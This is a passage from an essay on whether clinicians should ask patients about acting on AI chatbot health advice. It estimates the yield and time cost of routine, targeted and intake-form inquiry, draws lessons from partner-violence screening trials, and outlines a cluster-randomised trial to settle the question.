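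The value for s is probably too high. It should cover only people who would have stayed silent unless asked, but Ben-Arye and colleagues' study also included supplement users who would have mentioned their supplements anyway. If 30 of every 100 users would have done so, and all 30 said yes when asked, then only 17 of the other 70 said yes, which is 24%. Using 24% for s lowers the yield from 2 to 1.

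The inputs are also not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Patients who have done something risky may be the least willing to admit it. Bowen Wan's parents allege that she was secretly tapering her epilepsy drug. Her disclosure would have been among the most important and the least likely. Such patients lower the yield further without changing any of the averages.

The calculation also leaves out the time spent after a patient says yes. If the clinician asks about chatbots directly and 70 of the 150 users admit to using them, two minutes with each adds 2 hours and 20 minutes. Each useful answer then takes nearly five and a half hours in the cautious case.

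1,000 patients would produce 0.03 useful answers if every input took its least favourable value, and 105 if every input took its most favourable. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide to settle whether routine inquiry is worthwhile. The calculation can show that research on this question should focus on m.

### What happened with partner violence

Kim's comparison with asking about abuse has an advantage over most analogies, because researchers have run large trials on whether doctors should ask all women about violence from a partner. As with chatbot advice, patients often keep quiet, partly out of fear, and a clinician who doesn't ask may treat an injury without learning its cause.

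MacMillan and colleagues (2009), in *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence in Health Care Settings*, enrolled 6,743 women at clinics and hospitals in Ontario. The screening group filled in a questionnaire about violence before their visit, and staff passed any positive result to the clinician, who decided what to do. The comparison group filled in the same questionnaire after the visit. Over the next 18 months, violence recurred for 46% of the abused women in the screening group and 53% in the comparison group. The difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 2.12), and more than 40% of the women dropped out. The women reported no harm from screening.

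Klevens and colleagues (2012) ran a trial with 2,708 women at primary care centres in and around Chicago. Some answered screening questions about partner violence and received a list of services, some received only the list, and some received neither. A year later the groups did not differ in quality of life or in how often violence had recurred.

A 2015 Cochrane review by O'Doherty and colleagues covered 13 trials with 14,959 women. Screening roughly tripled the odds that clinicians identified a woman experiencing violence (odds ratio 2.95, 95% confidence interval 1.79 to 4.87). Only two of the trials measured violence afterwards, and neither found a reduction.

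So asking raised detection much more than it improved women's lives. The US Preventive Services Task Force still recommended in 2018 that clinicians screen women of reproductive age. It relied on trials in which women received continuing support, such as repeated home visits, not on any trial showing that asking alone helped.

A clinician can do far more about a patient stopping a medicine than about a violent partner. If a patient has halved her levothyroxine because of a chatbot, the doctor can explain the error and she can take the full dose the next morning. For much chatbot advice, detection should therefore lead to benefit more easily than it did for violence. It may be just as hard to help a patient who trusts the chatbot more than the doctor, or depends on it for company, because one conversation in a clinic will rarely change that.

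The trials also give researchers a reason to be careful about how they measure success. A clinic that starts asking about chatbots will almost certainly record more disclosures, because it recorded almost none before. That rise would show that asking gets patients to disclose, but not that any patient was better off.

### Everyone, some patients, or one line on a form

Targeted inquiry depends on choosing the right reasons to ask. It seems reasonable to ask when a new symptom or test result is unexplained, as in the case of the man with bromide poisoning, or when a patient has stopped, refused or not collected a medicine. It also seems reasonable to ask in mental health care, partly because chatbots can affect patients there even without giving bad advice. Kahlon and colleagues describe a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia, stable on an antipsychotic, who asked ChatGPT about safety at home.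 He came to read its generic answers as personal warnings, stopped his medicine and relapsed.

The fourth reason to ask is upcoming surgery, because an anaesthetist or surgeon needs an exact list of what the patient is taking. A patient who has restarted a herb or stopped a heart medicine on a chatbot's suggestion can face consequences within days. No study has tested any of the four reasons as a trigger for asking about chatbots.

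The cautious yield allows a rough comparison. Suppose one patient in five meets at least one of the four conditions, and these patients account for half of the useful disclosures. Suppose also that a written question prompts half as many disclosures as a spoken one, as in Hensrud and colleagues' study of supplements, and that the clinician spends one minute with each of the 35 patients who tick yes.

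| For every 1,000 patients | Clinician time | Useful disclosures | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inquiry, aloud | 500 minutes | 2 | About 4 hours |
| Targeted inquiry, aloud | 100 minutes | 1 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One item on the intake form | 35 minutes | 1 | About 35 minutes |

Routine inquiry finds the most useful disclosures but looks worse when a clinic considers only what it adds to targeted inquiry. Going from the 200 targeted patients to all 1,000 takes another 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, and brings one more useful disclosure. With the more generous values for u and m, each extra disclosure would take a little over an hour, which many clinics might accept.

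Most triggers for targeted inquiry appear after the patient has already changed something, and sometimes after the damage, a weakness the table leaves out. Asking a healthy-looking man about his plans might have prevented the harm, whereas asking about an unexplained blood result can only shorten it. Clinicians who target their questions also have to guess again whom to ask, although a missed prescription is a much better guide than a patient's age.

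The form seems to take the least effort for the clinic because patients do most of the work. But of every 1,000 patients, 42 have followed chatbot advice and would not volunteer it, and about 32 of them would leave the item blank or answer no. Routinely asking aloud would miss about 22. Each "no" may also falsely reassure the clinician. Kahlon and colleagues argue against reducing screening to a single intake item, and they found no validated questions that a clinic could use for one.

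Lamoureaux suggests an even easier measure, putting up signs around the clinic that explain what AI chatbots can and can't do. The signs could also invite patients to mention what a chatbot has told them. That would help patients who only need permission to bring it up, but would do little for those who are afraid to.

KFF found that 29% of adults use AI for health at least monthly, nearly as many as the 32% who had used it in the past year. Most users are therefore regular ones, and a patient who reports using a chatbot in March will probably still be using one in May. They may, however, have acted on new advice in between. A clinic could ask once a year whether a patient uses a chatbot for health, and at other visits ask only what they have started, stopped or put off because of its advice. That would suit a person with diabetes who comes every three months better than the same opening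 question four times a year.

### A trial that could decide

Before any trial, interviewers from outside the clinic could ask 2,000 patients in detail after their visits what each had changed and why. If 60 in every 1,000 had followed chatbot advice, the interviewers would find about 120 cases. Pharmacists and doctors who had not met the patients could then judge which cases called for a change in care. The estimated share would fall between about 5% and 15% if the true share were 10%, and between about 22% and 38% if it were 30%. That is precise enough to tell the cautious value of m from the generous one. If only two or three of the 120 cases called for a change in care, there would be little reason to go on to a trial.

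If the share were larger, researchers could randomly assign clinics to four groups: the usual history, routine inquiry aloud, targeted inquiry for the four reasons above, and one item on the intake form. Assigning clinics would be better than assigning patients, because a doctor who routinely asks some patients will find it hard not to ask the others. Outside interviewers would question a sample of patients in every group after the visit, as MacMillan and colleagues did with their comparison group, to count what each method missed.

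The main result should be the number of patients whose care changed because of chatbot advice they had followed, as judged by assessors who don't know which group each patient was in. Pharmacy records could show whether patients were back on their medicines three months later. To test the main objections, the researchers would also need to record the length of visits, whether staff asked less about smoking and alcohol, and whether patients felt judged.

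The trial would have to be large. In the cautious case, about 1.8 patients in 1,000 would have their care changed after the usual history, because some patients who have followed chatbot advice mention it without being asked. Routine inquiry would raise this to 3.8. The trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more to allow for similarities among patients of the same clinic. In the generous case, about 1,800 in each group would be enough. Distinguishing routine from targeted inquiry would take over 50,000 in each group in the cautious case and about 8,600 in the generous one.

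The interviews would also hide some of the benefit of asking. An interviewer who learns that a patient has stopped an anticoagulant must tell the doctor, which protects the patient but makes the comparison group healthier than it would have been. Interviewing only a random tenth of patients would limit this effect, and the pharmacy records of the other nine tenths would show what happened when nobody intervened.
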